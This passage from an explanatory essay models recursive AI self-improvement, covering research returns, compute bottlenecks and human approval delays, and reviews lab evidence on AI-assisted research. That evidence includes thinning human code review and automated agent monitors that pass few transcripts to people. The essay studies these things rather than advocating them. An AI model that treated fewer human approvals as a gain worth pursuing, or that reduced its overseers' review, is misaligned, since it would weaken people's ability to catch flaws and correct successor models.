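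Tadepalli's calculation is short enough to follow in full. He estimates that efficiency grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year and research staff by a factor of about 2.4. The two growth rates, as logarithms, are 0.92 and 0.86, and the first divided by the second is 1.07. He looks mainly at the cost of running a model, where earlier work looked at the cost of training one, because the running cost determines how many AI researchers fit on a given set of chips. When he varied the inputs over their plausible ranges, r came out above 1 in 56% of cases. (His full model lets people keep a share of the research, which adds another condition.)

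The figure of 0.92 is an average of four estimates that differ widely. One uses the prices of openly available language models. After adjusting for better hardware, the cost of reaching a given score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, fell by a factor of about 3.2 per year. Used alone, this estimate would make r about 1.4. The lowest estimate comes from Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained old network designs with and without particular innovations. They accounted for a nearly 7,000-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but only a 2.6-fold gain was independent of the size of the training run. Used alone, this estimate would make r about 0.1.

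The low figure may be more relevant for a holder who can't get more chips. If most past improvements helped only because training runs kept growing, similar improvements would do little for a holder whose training runs stay the same size. Cunningham and colleagues suggest, however, that companies with growing supplies of chips had good reason to look for methods that work well at large scale, while a holder with a fixed supply would look for methods that work well at small scale. That is plausible, but nobody knows how many such methods are left to find.

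### Computing power for experiments

AI research also needs chips to run experiments, and an oracle can't make more chips by thinking. Tadepalli leaves this computing power out of his model, though he calls it one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. How much it matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, usually written σ (sigma), which measures how easily one input can replace another. Formally, it is the percentage by which a cost-minimising firm changes the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. The elasticity is near zero for taxis and drivers, because a second driver is no use in a taxi that already has one. It is high for weedkiller and people with hoes, because either can clear the same weeds.

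With equal weights on computing power (K) and thinking (L), the standard formula for research effort is:

R = (½K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Suppose K stays at 1 while AI multiplies the amount of thinking. Research effort, which starts at 1, then rises as follows.

| Elasticity σ | Ten times the thinking | A thousand times the thinking | Ceiling on effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
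| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | None |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | None |

The formula needs a limiting form when σ is 0 or 1. When σ is below 1, extra thinking raises research effort only up to a ceiling, so the holder gets a burst of progress and then has to wait for more chips.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out what this means for the cycle when chips stay fixed. If σ is above 1, r still has to exceed 1. If σ is exactly 1, r has to exceed 1 divided by the weight on thinking, which is 2 when the weights are equal. If σ is below 1, growth can explode only if ideas become easier to find as efficiency rises. In that case human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

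They then tried to measure σ using 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one firm in one year. Over that time, chips became much cheaper relative to staff, and the firms used much more computing power per employee. A straightforward reading is that they were substituting computing power for staff, which gives a σ of 2.58.

Models also grew over the same years, so an experiment on a near-frontier model needed more and more computing power. Whitfill and Wu therefore reran the analysis using near-frontier experiments instead of raw computing power. These experiments had become more expensive relative to staff, yet the firms kept paying for them. This time they estimated σ at −0.10. The theory rules out negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for taxis and drivers.

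So the same data supports either an explosion that chips don't limit or no explosion. Whitfill and Wu point out that if the straightforward version were right, adding the size of training runs to the calculation should not have changed the answer, but it changed completely. The straightforward version is also less stable than they suggest. When they calculated computing costs another way, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the threshold of 1.

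The evidence for the other version has a serious weakness as well. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was a third of training computing at every firm and in every year, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. The exact fraction matters little, because only changes over time affect the result. But they acknowledge that if the fraction did change, the second estimate could be badly wrong. In a 2026 paper with Cunningham, they call these findings "inconclusive".

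The statistical dispute rests on a disagreement about how much researchers can learn from small experiments. Some people expect chips to be a bottleneck because they think ideas eventually need testing at full scale. Others don't, because they think better researchers can choose their experiments more carefully and run them on smaller models. If results from runs a thousandth of the full size carry over reliably to full-size models, the same chips can run a thousand times as many useful experiments.

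A single gain of that sort raises the ceiling once, and then research effort runs into it again. The ceiling would keep rising only if each oracle were better than the last at predicting large runs from small ones, because the number of useful experiments would then grow along with the amount of thinking. The holder could therefore ask the oracle how to improve these predictions, and could track the size of test runs to find out early whether chips will stop the cycle. If several generations of oracles all need test runs of about the same size, the bottleneck is probably real.

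### Whether the loop is strong enough now

In their model, Cunningham and colleagues treat the link between research effort and efficiency as something to measure, rather than assuming that effort rises in step with efficiency. Cunningham works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and most of his eight co-authors are academic economists. They ask about "self-sustaining acceleration" because people use "recursive self-improvement" in too many senses. Their term means that AI progress speeds up while human labour, training chips and other outside inputs stay fixed.

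The model has two feedback loops. Existing algorithms make it easier or harder to find the next improvement. In addition, better algorithms produce a more capable AI, which helps to find further improvements. Each link in a loop has an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing caused by a 1% change in another. Multiplying the elasticities along a loop gives the strength of that loop. After some rearrangement, the condition for self-sustaining acceleration is:

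return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

The return to research is the same ratio of growth rates as r. Cunningham and colleagues set it at 1 because they estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each tripled every year. They count both staff and computing power for experiments as research effort.

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI built to put results from many tests on one scale. In past data, scores have risen by about 4.5 points with each doubling of training computing power. They assume that doubling efficiency raises the score by the same amount.

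That leaves how much research effort rises with capability, for which they have almost no direct evidence. Instead, they calculate how much it would have to rise for the cycle to keep its pace. If the return to research is 1, each doubling of efficiency has to double research effort. A doubling of efficiency adds 4.5 points, so each point has to raise research effort by about 15%.

Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate of the actual figure. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped its engineers at all. Staff at Anthropic later reported that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point. At that rate, doubling efficiency raises research effort by just under half. It would have to double research effort for the loops to sustain themselves,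 so they conclude that the loops are not yet strong enough.

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very probably too high, and it covers only the human part of research. A lower figure would strengthen their conclusion. Their model allows another check, which they don't carry out. If firms spend sensibly, the response of research effort to capability equals the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers, multiplied by a factor of between 0.15 and 0.3. Even at the top of that range, a company would have to spend more than half of its research budget on running AI to reach the 15% threshold. They think the real share is still low compared with spending on staff and experiments, though no company publishes it.

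A higher estimate of the return to research could reverse the answer. The tripling of efficiency each year comes from a 2024 study of the first stage of training. Cunningham and colleagues also list a 2026 estimate by Anson Ho, which covers every stage and puts the gain at ten times a year. If that is right and research effort still only triples each year, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7% a point, so the 9% would be enough. But research effort may also be growing faster than before, which would lower the return. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had risen a hundredfold in six months.

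The conclusion is therefore reasonable but fragile, and the paper presents it that way. In a METR note (2026) about an earlier version of the paper, Cunningham and Whitfill called the calibration "very loose" and said they couldn't rule out a substantial acceleration. They also expect the response to capability to rise. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 did far more for research than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, because GPT-2 was too weak to help anyone design its successor.

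Even if the condition holds at first, it may later fail, because AI will probably improve some parts of the design much faster than others. Suppose two necessary parts of training cost the same, and the oracle can improve only one of them. Making that part ten times as efficient cuts the total cost by 45%, and even eliminating its cost would cut the total by only half. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt", which ends when the part the oracle can't improve accounts for nearly all of the cost.

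Something similar happened within a single task in a METR experiment. AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but stopped making much progress after a few thousand dollars per run. People went on finding improvements, at roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare such an agent to a robot that helps to pick apples, and the easy research gains to low-hanging fruit.

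This is good evidence that running one AI for longer won't produce a long acceleration. It is weaker evidence against acceleration through the design cycle, in which the holder replaces the AI with a more capable successor. The important measurement there is how much further each new model gets before it stalls, which can't be read from one agent's curve.

Selling the oracle's answers could strengthen the loop, because the holder can spend the revenue on more chips for training and experiments. That would ease the shortage that worries Whitfill and Wu. Cunningham and colleagues include this effect in a larger version of their model but leave it out of the calculation, partly because they expect it to work more slowly than the software loop.

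The oracle might also speed up only the research that helps design its successor. Software is easy to test automatically, so successive oracles could become very good at making AI training cheaper. Each could design the next one faster while being hardly any better at medicine or other problems where feedback is slow or unclear.

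## How much time the human steps add

The growth calculations above leave out the time the holder's staff need, which may be weeks or months in every generation. A faster oracle doesn't necessarily shorten this time.

### The length of one cycle

A simple formula for the length of a design cycle, in days, is:

T = H + X + D/s

H is the time the human steps take. X is the time training and experiments take, which would remain even if people had nothing to do. D is the time the first oracle needs for the design work, and s is how many times faster the current oracle does that work.

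Suppose D is 300 days and H and X are 60 days each. The first cycle takes 420 days. An oracle ten times as fast finishes its design in 30 days, but the cycle still takes 150, so it is only 2.8 times as fast. This is a case of Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl. If a fraction f of a job becomes s times as fast, the whole job becomes this many times as fast:

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

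Here f is 300/420, or 71%. A faster oracle can make the cycle at most 3.5 times as fast, because 120 of the original 420 days don't depend on the oracle.

The same reasoning gives the most a holder can gain by removing people. Without them the cycle takes X + D/s days, so it speeds up by a factor of:

(H + X + D/s) / (X + D/s) = 1 + H/(X + D/s)

For the first oracle in the example, this factor is 1.17, so removing all the people gains little. As the oracle gets faster, D/s shrinks towards zero and the factor rises towards 1 + H/X, which is 2 when H and X are equal. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* suggests that this growing gain may justify replacing a person with something worse in other respects. But the gain is limited unless X is zero, and training a large network takes a long time whether a person or an AI runs it.

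H should include only the time when everything else is waiting for a person. If reviewers spend 40 days reading the code during a 60-day training run, the review adds no time to the cycle. Some human steps can't overlap with other work in this way, since nobody can judge test results before the tests have run. Other steps can, but a holder who saves time by starting training before the reviewers have finished may have to throw the run away and lose the money spent on it.

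### Ten generations

Now suppose the oracle's ability and its speed-up s both double each generation, while D stays at 300 days. The table shows how many days have passed by the end of each generation.

| Generations completed | Ability (start = 1) | H = X = 0 | H = 60, X = 0 | H = X = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 300 | 360 | 420 |
| 2 | 4 | 450 | 570 | 690 |
| 4 | 16 | 563 | 803 | 1,043 |
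| 6 | 64 | 591 | 951 | 1,311 |
| 8 | 256 | 598 | 1,078 | 1,558 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 599 | 1,199 | 1,799 |

With no delays, each cycle takes half as long as the one before, and any number of generations would fit within 600 days, so ability would become infinite on day 600. If human steps add 60 days to each cycle, ten generations take twice as long, and ability never becomes infinite.

But growth is still very fast. The tenth design takes about 14 hours, so nearly all of the tenth cycle is H and X. By then each doubling takes about 60 days in one case and 120 in the other, which is roughly 68-fold or 8-fold growth a year. Cunningham and colleagues put the recent growth of algorithmic efficiency at about threefold a year. Efficiency isn't the same as ability, but even a cycle with four months of human work and training per generation would look fast by comparison.

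The pressure to remove people differs much more between the two cases. In the tenth generation, removing them would make the cycle about a hundred times as fast if X were zero, but only twice as fast if X were 60 days.

Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, examine how AI could affect an economy that automates more and more of its work, including research. They distinguish two kinds of growth explosion. In a Type I explosion, the growth rate rises without limit but is finite at every moment. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite by some date. They apply the distinction to economic output, but it works equally well for an AI's ability.

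A fixed human delay rules out Type II, because only so many generations fit into a year and each multiplies ability by a finite amount. Type I is still possible, because the delay doesn't limit the size of each step. If successive oracles were two, four and eight times as able as their predecessors, growth would keep accelerating even though the cycles never got shorter. Steps of a constant size can also produce fast growth if they are large enough. A tenfold improvement every 60 days is more than a millionfold a year.

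*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* reaches a related result with a continuous model. Its main quantity, a reproduction number, compares how strongly better AI feeds back into research with how quickly research gets harder. Above 1, a small lead over the expected path grows, and below 1 it fades. The delay before an improvement leads to better research doesn't affect whether the lead grows or fades, but it limits how fast the lead can grow. In each delay, a small lead can multiply by no more than the reproduction number, however much research is done. With a reproduction number of 2 and a delay of half a year, which the paper assumes as plausible but doesn't measure, the lead can at most quadruple in a year.

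In that model, people also affect the reproduction number, because only some improvements survive evaluation and reach the successor. Suppose the number would be 1.5 if every improvement got through. If overworked reviewers let only 60% through, it falls to 0.9, and leads fade. A shortage of reviewers could therefore stop the cycle from amplifying its own gains, which is a bigger effect than slowing it down.

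The ten-generation example also depends heavily on H staying at 60 days. Here is what happens if it doesn't, with X at zero.

| What H does in each generation | Human steps over ten generations (days) | Total (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Halves | 120 | 719 |
| Stays at 60 days | 600 | 1,199 |
| Grows by 10% | 956 | 1,556 |
| Doubles | 61,380 | 61,979 |

If H halves every time, an unlimited number of generations fits into 720 days, and ability again becomes infinite. But the human steps would then take under three hours in the tenth generation and ten seconds in the twentieth, and ten seconds is too short for a person to properly approve a new AI. At the other extreme, an oracle twice as able might produce designs that take twice as long to understand. Ten generations would then take about 170 years, and ability would grow roughly in a straight line. The middle rows seem more likely than either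 extreme, though that is a guess.

### People as a share of the research

People slow the research down, but they also contribute to it, for example by noticing that a result looks wrong or suggesting something the AI hadn't tried. The important question is how well more AI can make up for the number of people staying fixed.

One common way to combine the two is:

research effort = AI^α · human^(1−α)

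The exponent α (alpha) is the weight on AI and lies between 0 and 1. Doubling both inputs doubles the effort. Doubling only the AI multiplies it by 2^α, which is 1.74 if α is 0.8.

In the research-growth model, AI labour rises in proportion to software efficiency A. If the number of people stays fixed, effort rises as A^α, and the growth equation becomes:

growth rate of A ∝ A^(αλ−β)

Growth speeds up only if αλ > β, which is the same as α·r > 1 because r = λ/β. If AI does everything, α = 1 and this becomes the earlier condition, r > 1.

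With r at 1.2, the acceleration continues if α is 0.9, because their product is 1.08, but stops if α is 0.8, because the product is 0.96. People can therefore have a weight of up to about 17% before they stop the acceleration. That limit falls to about 7% at Tadepalli's central estimate of r, 1.07, and rises to 47% at 1.89, the highest central estimate for language models.

Passing and failing look much alike at first, as they do when r is close to 1. If λ is 1, r is 1.2 and the first doubling of efficiency takes a year, the second takes 11.5 months when α is 0.9 and 12.3 months when α is 0.8. Ten doublings take 8.2 years when α is 0.9 and 11.1 years when it is 0.8.

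A company's budget gives some idea of α, because at a firm that spends sensibly, each input's share of spending equals its weight. If the firm spends badly, the shares still reflect how much it believes each input matters. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. Counting everything else as AI labour would put α at two thirds, so r would have to exceed 1.5. That overstates α, because much of the rest is spent on chips for experiments, and a better oracle doesn't multiply those. However, the estimate predates capable coding agents, and the share spent on salaries may have fallen since.

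### When people are hard to replace

The formula with α assumes an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1, so enough extra AI can always make up for missing people. Aghion and colleagues think an elasticity below 1 is the natural case for research, because above 1 researchers wouldn't be essential, and accumulating machines would make growth explode under fairly general conditions, even without new automation.

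One model divides research into many tasks, some done by machines and the rest by people. If people always do the same tasks, adding more machines eventually makes almost no difference, and progress depends on the number of researchers. Automating more tasks gives a one-time boost, but in most versions of the model it doesn't raise the long-run growth rate.

The result changes if machines keep taking over tasks. The same researchers then concentrate on fewer tasks, so each remaining task gets more attention. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year, exponential growth can continue without extra researchers.

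In their equations, the ceiling at any moment depends on w, the share of tasks left to people, and σ, the elasticity of substitution. With unlimited machines, research effort can reach at most (1/w)^(1/(1−σ)) times what the same people would manage alone.

| Share of tasks left to people | Ceiling if σ = 0 | Ceiling if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4 |
| 10% | 10 | 100 |
| 1% | 100 | 10,000 |

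These ceilings are higher than the earlier ones for a fixed stock of chips because here the people move to whatever work is left. A fixed human contribution eventually limits growth, but a company whose staff do 1% of the tasks might not reach that limit for a long time.

The table overstates how easily people can divide the remaining work. Twenty engineers can review twenty pieces of code at once, but a budget approval goes no faster with twenty directors than with five. If the last 1% consists mostly of decisions that a few people have to make together, adding staff will help little, and it is better to treat it as a delay.

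An explosion doesn't always need complete automation, though. In one of Aghion and colleagues' examples, machines do half the tasks in both production and research, with an elasticity of 1. Output can become infinite in finite time if new ideas raise it strongly enough, because the economy keeps investing in more machines. (Jones has since marked a step of the published proof as wrong, and credits the economist Philip Trammell with a correct one.) A holder with a fixed set of chips can't keep adding machines, and the model leaves out the delays that would prevent an infinite result.

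Later work calls the hard-to-automate tasks "weak links". In a preliminary paper, *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimate that in the American industries they studied, machines' productivity at a given task has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than people's. The gains from automation therefore come mainly from the machine's continued improvement after it takes over a task. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, reports figures from the paper in which output is only 4% higher by 2040. Bayesian Investor, a blogger who heard Jones speak, objects in *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) that growth reaches just 13% a year by 2040 even in Jones's fastest scenario. The blogger expects at least 30%, because he thinks automation will come sooner.

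That dispute is about whole economies, including farms and hospitals, whereas an AI company does most of its research on computers. The slow forecasts are therefore weak evidence about how long a design cycle takes. Jones (2026) makes a more relevant point in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, which is that computers invert matrices at enormous speed, but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

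### Which human steps can shrink

Reading and coding are the easiest steps to shorten. An oracle can summarise its own design, and a second AI can look for mistakes in it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an account of how the company uses its Claude models to develop new ones, says that writing code or running an experiment takes almost no human time, though both still use computing power. Routine review is also starting to take less human time. At Anthropic, an automated reviewer reads proposed code changes before they are merged, but human review has still become a bottleneck.

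Anthropic says people are still better at deciding which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. It also suggests that this "research taste" may be one more ability that AI lacks for a while and then acquires. That could well be right about judging experiments. But people choose the aim of the whole cycle because the aim is theirs, whether or not they are better at choosing it. A holder who accepts every aim the oracle recommends has given that choice away. This step needn't take long, though, since a holder who always wants a more accurate oracle has to decide that only once.

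Approving large spending is slower. An oracle can prepare the case for a new training run, but the people who approve it answer to investors and lenders and will probably want more time as the sums grow. Cunningham and colleagues point out that regulation or slow adoption may also keep staff doing work that AI could do equally well for the same price.

Building hardware can take longer than any other step, but it doesn't delay every generation. A company with spare chips can train several successors before it needs a new data centre, and then it may have to wait years. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* gives an example with two milestones, where the second needs a hundred times the computing power of the first. A developer with eight times the power it needs at the first milestone doesn't have to wait for construction, but one with only twice as much has to wait before it reaches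 the second. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why H could look small for several generations and then jump. Robots might one day do the construction, and the wait would then count towards X instead of H, though it wouldn't necessarily be shorter.

As designs come faster, the oracle may have a better one ready before the staff have finished approving the last. Aghion and colleagues describe a similar problem in an economy where machines do the first step of each invention and people do the second. As the first step gets faster, each invention goes out of date sooner, so people earn less by working on it. In the extreme case, people stop doing this work and growth tapers off. The oracle's holder can avoid this more easily, by skipping some designs and approving larger steps less often.

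One way to do this is to ask the oracle for a fourfold improvement instead of a twofold one, and build only that. The oracle still only answers questions, but it lacks test results from the intermediate design, so the larger step is more likely to fail. Late in the example with H and X each at 60 days, a cycle takes about 120 days. A twofold step that always works gives one doubling per cycle. A fourfold step that works half the time takes 240 days on average to give two doublings, which is the same pace, so the larger step is faster only if it succeeds more than half the time.

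The other way is to let a program build and test several successors in a row, with people approving only the last. This keeps the intermediate tests, but it makes the program and the oracle together an agent. With H and X at 60 days, ten generations take this long:

| People approve | Days for ten generations |
|---|---|
| Every generation | 1,799 |
| Every second generation | 1,499 |
| Every fifth generation | 1,319 |
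| Only the tenth | 1,259 |

Most of the saving comes from the first reductions in how often the holder approves a generation. Approving every second generation instead of every one saves 300 days, while approving only the tenth instead of every fifth saves 60. A holder in a hurry has a fairly good reason to approve less often, but a much weaker one to wait until the end. Even approving every fifth generation is a considerable risk, since a flaw in the first successor could pass into four more before anybody looked.

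## What AI laboratories' own development shows

Companies that build AI now use their existing models to help build the next ones, and some publish figures about it. The figures give some idea of how much an AI speeds up research and which parts of the work still depend on people. They are only a partial test of the design cycle, because the companies no longer restrict these models to answering questions. The models are agents that write code, run it, start experiments and hand tasks to other agents. But people still set the aims and approve the releases, as the holder of an oracle would. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), staff set the company's research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

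Among the five invented generations of oracle, the nearest match is generation 4, which runs its own trials and leaves people to build the successor. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in October 2025 that the field had reached "AI that improves bits of the next AI, with increasing autonomy", a remark that appears in Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?*

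### Improving bits of the next AI

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which gives its answers as code, works on components of this kind. A language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic test scores each new version, and the search continues from the versions that score well. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) count AlphaEvolve among the systems whose discoveries have gone back into the infrastructure of AI development. AI is therefore improving the process that produces AI, though only one component at a time.

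People do much of their work in a search like this before it starts, when they decide what the test should measure. Anyone can time a program without understanding why it is fast, so the method suits small parts of a design that a computer can score with little compute. It is much less suited to designing a whole successor, because each score could require a full training run.

In July 2026, OpenAI advertised a more direct case, saying that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the post-training of a smaller model, Luna, and had saved researchers several weeks. Post-training is the later stage of training, which turns a network that predicts text into a useful assistant. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, point out that the 81-page system card, OpenAI's official description of its new models, doesn't mention this contribution. Luna may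 count as a successor, since an earlier AI helped to make it. But Luna is smaller than that AI, so the case is evidence of time saved and offers little evidence about whether an AI can produce something better than itself.

### From suggesting code to running it

From about 2023 to 2025, Anthropic's engineers used AI much as a holder's staff would use an oracle. They asked a chatbot for short pieces of code and copied the output into their text editors. In 2025 Claude began to run code itself, so the engineers no longer had to copy its answers by hand.

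Anthropic has tracked how many lines of code each engineer merges into the company's shared codebase per day. The number stayed flat from 2021 through 2024 and began to climb in 2025. It climbed faster in 2026, when the models started working alone for longer stretches, and by the second quarter the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Claude's share of the merged code was in the low single digits before Anthropic previewed its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, and was over 80% by May 2026.

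Output per engineer hardly changed while people relayed the AI's answers, then rose sharply once they stopped. This is the closest thing to a comparison between an AI that answers and an AI that acts, and at face value it supports Gwern's argument that agents outcompete tools.

However, the models improved over the same period. In March 2024 Claude Opus 3 could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes. A year later Claude Sonnet 3.7 could complete tasks that take an hour and a half, and a year after that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks that take twelve hours. A chatbot that saves someone four minutes at a time could not have transformed a company, whether or not it could run its own code. If engineers had received Opus 4.6 only as a chatbot, their output might also have risen a good deal. Better models can explain the second bend in the curve, in 2026, and so can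 greater willingness to let them work unsupervised, but the change from answering to acting can't, because Claude had already been running code for a year by then.

Anthropic also had no significant chatbot in 2021 and 2022, so only the last two of the four flat years are evidence about chatbots. Measuring merged code favours agents, too. An engineer who asks a chatbot why a training run keeps crashing may fix the problem by changing one line, which saves days but adds almost nothing to the amount of merged code.

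Better records don't necessarily solve the problem. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026, using logs of who used which AI tool and how much. Most Cursor use came before mid-2025 and most Claude Code use came after, so the researchers couldn't separate the effect of changing tools from the effect of time passing. (Cursor is a code editor with AI built in.) They also tried to estimate how much each new model had contributed. As a check, they added a fake release in August 2025, when no new model came out, and it appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones.

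A proper comparison would give the same model to two groups of engineers and let it run code for only one of them. Until someone does that, Anthropic's figures are consistent with a large penalty for restricting an AI to answering questions, but they don't measure its size.

### How much faster the work goes

Estimates of how much AI helps vary widely, partly because they measure different things. In the table, the software company's figures use the pull request as their unit. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code that a colleague normally reviews before it is added.

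| What someone measured or estimated | Gain | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per engineer per day at Anthropic, second quarter of 2026 | 8 times | 2024 |
| Output, by the estimate of Anthropic research staff, March 2026 | about 4 times | The same people without AI |
| Speed-up of labour at Anthropic, by Redwood Research's estimate | about 1.55 times | Work without AI |
| Pull requests per developer at the software company, April 2026 | 2.09 times | Early 2025 |
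| The part of the software company's gain that He and colleagues attribute to AI | 1.46 times | The same developers before they used AI |

The eightfold figure is the easiest to discount, and Anthropic itself says it almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. A possible reason appears in the software company's records. By April 2026 the AI-related rise in pull requests per developer was about 1.8-fold on one of the study's estimates, while the lines of code those developers changed rose about 2.2-fold, so the changes had become longer. Longer changes may do more, but nobody at either company measured how much the extra code accomplished.

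The fourfold figure comes from a poll of 130 people across Anthropic's research teams. They estimated how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's most capable model, compared with what they would have produced without AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. The median estimate was about four times as much. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have thought hard about the question and because METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

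Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts the gain far lower, at about 1.55 times for all labour and 1.75 times for research engineering alone. The group, which works on AI safety, has low confidence in these numbers. It also thinks Anthropic employees who have considered the matter in some detail would give a figure closer to 1.5 than to 4. This is an outsider's guess about insiders' opinions, so it is weak evidence on its own, but it is close to the 1.46 that He and colleagues reached by a different method at a different company.

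Cunningham and colleagues used the fourfold figure to estimate that each point on the capability index raises research effort by about 9%. If the true gain is 1.55 times, each point adds less than 3%, which is too little for self-sustaining acceleration even at the lower threshold of 7%.

Surveys of this kind generally have a poor record. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) concluded that another staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It objected to the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing. But METR also said the report overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it completely. A company could therefore be wrong about its staff's productivity and still not be concerned enough about acceleration.

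Figures on the use of AI are more precise, but it is harder to infer progress from them. In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation ran 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work, up from less than one before June. The median researcher's use would have cost more than $600 a day at the prices OpenAI charges its customers. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* sensibly treats the 3.1 figure as a measure of how much work people hand over, not how many researchers the agents could replace. The figure includes time that agents spend on dead ends.

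At He and colleagues' company, monthly spending on Claude Code rose about twentyfold between July 2025 and April 2026, from $42 to $856 per developer, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold. Some of that increase replaced spending on Cursor, but a holder who judged progress by AI spending would still greatly overestimate it.

OpenAI also reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026. But the company's supply of chips had also grown a lot, and more chips allow more experiments with or without agents. Results on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, have the same problem. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, considers an upward bend in those results the clearest signal of acceleration, but he warns that an unusually large, unsustainable increase in training computing power might explain one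 striking result. Overall, he thinks AI has made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to cause a large acceleration. That seems about right for the first half of 2026, given the evidence above.

### Work that waits for review

Anthropic gives no figures for its bottleneck in human code review, but He and colleagues report figures on code review at the software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year, and the company met the target in the tenth month. Total pull requests had grown 3.1-fold since early 2025, while the number of reviewers had grown 1.5-fold, so the average load per reviewer had about doubled.

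The company coped mostly by having people review less of the code.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that includes a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

People still did more reviewing in total than before. If total pull requests grew 3.1-fold over the same period, the number that received a written human comment rose by about two thirds. But the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose about ninefold, and their share of the total rose from 11% to 32%.

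In the last section's examples, the time taken by the human steps stayed fixed, grew, or shrank with each generation. This company kept those steps short by letting people review a smaller share of the work, which none of those examples included. It was an ordinary software firm under ordinary commercial pressure, and no one had to decide that human review no longer mattered.

The results so far look fairly good. Engineers didn't reverse a larger share of the changes afterwards, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but add that these measures don't capture security incidents, hidden defects or code that later engineers will struggle to maintain. An AI company that reviews its training code in this way takes the same risk, but some of its mistakes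 may end up inside the next model.

Researchers disagree about what makes AI-written code slow to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, which found that people went through 11.8% more rounds when reviewing AI-generated code than human-written code. When He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month and allowed for size, they found no extra rounds, but AI-written changes still took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to approval. The second comparison is more careful, since AI-written changes tend to be larger, and large changes attract more discussion whoever wrote them.

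People also review little of what Anthropic's agents do. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at once on the company's most-used internal platform in August 2026. An automatic monitor checked every action before it took effect and blocked about one in 47,000. A separate system looked back over finished work and flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, which passed about 50 of them, or one in 2,000, to people. It's hard to see how people could review a much higher proportion unless the company ran fewer agents.

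AI code reviewers can catch bugs that skilled engineers miss. Anthropic ran its reviewer on past code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its website claude.ai.

### Choosing what to try next

AI does best at research when somebody else has already defined success. With each new release, Anthropic gives the model some code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 managed a speed-up of about 3 times on average, and in April 2026 Mythos Preview managed about 52 times. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. (The starting code leaves a lot of room for improvement, so nobody should expect real training to become 52 times as fast.)

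Anthropic has also given a group of agents something closer to a whole research project, an open AI safety problem about whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the fraction they closed of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents, which designed every experiment themselves, closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, for about $18,000 of computing. The result didn't carry over cleanly to full-size models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

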